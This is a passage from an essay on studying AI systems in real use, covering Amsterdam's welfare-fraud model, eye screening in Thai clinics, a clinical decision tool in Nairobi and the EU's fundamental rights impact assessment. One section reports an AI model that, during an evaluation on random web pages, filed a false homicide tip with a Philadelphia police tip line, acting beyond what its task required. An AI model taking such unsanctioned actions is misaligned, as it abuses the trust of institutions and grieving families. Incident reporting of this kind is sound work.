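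The elected city council could have debated that premise, but officials told its members about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, thought the city's many protocols had obscured questions such as when profiling is justified.

Stopping the pilot did not make the process fair either. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, who were biased against women and Dutch nationals according to its own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that going back was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human beings. One answer is that a city can apply a model to everyone at once, while caseworkers differ and can change their minds when an applicant explains. That is a reason to be cautious about the model, but not a reason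 to ignore bias among caseworkers. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

With the five steps, the city would have kept its bias tests and also measured how long an investigation delays a payment, whether flagged people can find out why they were flagged and talk to someone about it, and how many people entitled to welfare never apply. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients, feared that officials could "hide themselves behind digital walls". A researcher could study this by following flagged applicants through the process and noting whether anyone explained the flag to them.

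### Refused photographs in Thailand

Medicine has better-documented examples of what researchers learn by observing a tool in use. Google developed a deep-learning system that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In tests, it had done about as well as specialists. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the company wanted to know how care was delivered so that it could see where an algorithm might help or get in the way.

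In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs because their quality was too poor. Its designers had a good reason for this, since the system could miss the disease in a blurred picture. But nurses often had to take the pictures in rooms they could not darken properly, and patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean missing a day's work. Nurses found this frustrating when the eye looked healthy to them. Some discouraged patients from taking part in the trial, to spare them the journey.

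Accuracy figures usually cover only the photographs that a system accepts. A system that refuses 21 of every 100 photographs and is right on 95% of the rest gives a correct answer for about 75. The figures also leave out the other good at stake, the patient's time. The designers' caution protected patients from missed diagnoses, but it also cost patients bus fares and wages.

The study does not settle how cautious the system should be. Beede and colleagues mainly interviewed nurses, and a patient who has watched a relative go blind might happily make the journey. They also studied one early system, and better cameras, or software that can cope with darker pictures, would change the 21% rejection rate.

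A later study in Thailand's national screening programme, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, measured performance in live use. When that system reported disease, it was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 75.6% for specialists who read the images. The study still concluded that anyone introducing such a system must account for workflows and local conditions. Emma Beede, quoted in NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, recommended evaluating new systems in the clinic, with clinicians and patients, before deploying them widely. A health ministry could use the national study to judge whether the system finds the disease, and could learn from the nurses why patients were not coming back.

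### Warnings in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary and urgent care clinics in Nairobi. Together with OpenAI, it tested AI Consult, which uses a language model to check a clinician's notes and decisions during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The clinician can ignore the warning. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compares clinicians who had the tool with those who did not. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records for errors.

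Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. These are relative reductions, so if clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in 25 of 100 visits, those with it would make one in 21. The study found no significant difference in how patients said they were doing afterwards. Many people with minor illnesses recover whatever the clinician does, so a real benefit to a few patients would be hard to detect.

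This result also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. Penda had earlier put decision trees into its electronic records, but these could not handle the variety of cases its clinicians see. It then tried an early assistant based on a language model, and learned that it had to avoid tiring clinicians with alerts and work closely with them to increase uptake. During the study, Penda actively encouraged clinicians to use AI Consult and respond to its warnings. A hospital that installed the same software without this support might benefit much less.

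Of the two clinical studies, Penda's gives much stronger evidence of benefit, because it has a comparison group and thousands of visits. But it shows less about what the clinicians were trying to achieve. A clinician who leaves a serious warning unanswered may be tired, or may know that the patient cannot afford the test the program recommends. A measure of uptake counts both cases as failures. A researcher could ask clinicians why they left particular warnings unanswered. If many of the reasons were good, Penda should improve the warnings as well as encouraging clinicians to follow them.

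The error rates also involve a value judgement. The doctors who reviewed the records judged the treatment against what a good clinician would have done, based on the written notes. Those notes would seldom record kindness, or the time a clinician took to explain a diagnosis to a frightened mother.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

AI agents can also affect a practice where nobody meant to use them. In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send information about unsolved killings to the Philadelphia police. The model filled in the form, writing "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly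 murder* (2026).

*Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) explains that the model's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but did not mention submitting forms. The police website's system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator.

Anthropic describes this and several other kinds of incident in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and judges that the cases it has found "had minimal real-world impact". The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

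These judgements are compatible, because Anthropic assessed what the incidents had caused and the police assessed how long the company took to notice and tell them. But they start from different ideas of what matters. The police also pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. A tip line depends on investigators being able to assume that tips come from people who know something, and a false tip from a machine abuses that trust even if a spam filter catches it.

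The time a developer takes to discover an incident and then report it may be a useful criterion. The model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October (8 October according to Anthropic's own note). The company took 72 days to notice and nine more to tell anyone, so faster notification alone would have saved little time. If developers reported both intervals for every incident, outsiders could see whether monitoring was improving, which they could not learn from a rating of "minimal impact".

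In response, Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The police statement is an institution's public response, not a study of what detectives or families value. The victim's relatives might care less about the delay than about whether anyone had read their own messages to the tip line.

### Cost, speed and generalisation

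Fieldwork costs far more than rerunning a moral benchmark, but it can be cheap compared with building the wrong system. Amsterdam estimated that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte's contract. The Participation Council needed three meetings to raise the objection about proportionality. Two researchers spending a month in the welfare office would probably have cost a small fraction of the total.

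The council's members would have opposed even a model that worked, so their opposition doesn't show that they predicted the pilot's result. A city with fifty algorithms cannot send researchers to observe every one. It could reserve the full procedure for systems that can take away someone's income, liberty or medical care, and leave out systems with minor effects, such as those that sort the post. Fieldwork also takes up the time of the people being studied, and a welfare recipient who attends three meetings should be paid for it, as the consultants are.

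Developers may also object that a new model will have replaced the old one before the researchers finish. This is a serious problem for some findings. If a new model writes clearer warnings, last year's observations of how clinicians responded may no longer apply. Findings about the clinic rather than the software last longer. A Thai clinic that cannot darken its screening room will take poor photographs for any system, and Penda used what it had learned from its early assistant to design AI Consult. Evaluators could therefore run the fixed tests on every release and return to the clinic only when the tool gets a new task or staff start to use it differently.

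Studying the setting in advance does not work for a general-purpose agent that may be used on any website. Nobody could have studied the Philadelphia tip line beforehand, because the test used randomly selected pages. For such agents, developers have to restrict what the agent can do, watch it closely, and afterwards ask the people it affected.

Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that one can only really establish discrimination once it has occurred. Waiting for evidence from use therefore exposes people to the risk of discrimination. Amsterdam's early trial reduced this risk by having investigators recheck flagged applications without consequences for the applicants. However, it could not show how applicants would react to an investigation, since they did not face one.

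Critics are right that studying one office reveals little about the next. A regulator cannot use results from eleven clinics in Thailand to predict what share of photographs a system would refuse in Peru. Developers' own measurements can have the same limitation. Smart Check's error rates changed direction between two sets of applicants in the same city, although the developers had measured them carefully. Evaluators elsewhere can still use the question raised by the Thai study: what happens to a patient when the system refuses a picture?

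There are still few studies, and more would make it easier to tell which findings recur. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which uses five years of decisions to audit a working public employment system, notes that there is still limited evidence on how public-sector AI behaves within the organisations that use it. Research on Germany's employment service, for example, examined models that the service had never deployed.

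### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act could give organisations a legal reason to collect this kind of evidence. It requires certain users of high-risk AI systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use one. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The EU has postponed its start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

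The assessment has to describe:

- the process in which the organisation will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect in that particular context;
- what specific harms they risk;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the organisation will do if a harm occurs, including how people can complain.

A researcher who had studied a welfare office could contribute to almost all of these. Most officials could write, without leaving their desks, that flagged applicants risk a delayed payment. Someone who had talked to applicants could add that a three-week delay means borrowing from a relative, and that people avoid the complaints form because they fear a second investigation.

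The law allows such evidence but does not require it. A recital, which explains the law but is not binding, suggests that organisations could involve representatives of the affected groups where appropriate, so an organisation can complete the assessment without speaking to them. The Act also provides for a standard questionnaire, which will save time but may encourage short answers to questions that need detailed ones.

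Timing is another difficulty, because the assessment is done before first use and the third and fourth steps of the procedure come after first use. Article 27 partly allows for this by requiring an organisation to update its assessment if it finds that something in it has changed or is out of date. That should cover a bias that reverses in a pilot, but only if the organisation checks for such changes.

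The duty also does not cover some of the systems where fieldwork has been most useful. It applies to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so a city that built Smart Check today would probably have to do an assessment once the duty takes effect. AI that is high-risk because it is part of a medical device falls under a different provision, which Article 27 does not cover. A European clinic could therefore probably introduce an eye-screening system like Google's without assessing what happens to patients whose photographs it rejects.

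Where the duty applies, the organisation has to notify a supervisory authority of the results, but Article 27 does not say how serious a risk must be before the organisation has to abandon the system, and it does not give the affected groups a veto. Amsterdam carried out a human rights assessment of Smart Check and changed the model in response to the Participation Council's objections, but then started the pilot that the council had asked it not to run. The city abolished the council soon afterwards. An amendment (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) provides for a newer advisory council that again includes welfare clients, but it too can only advise.
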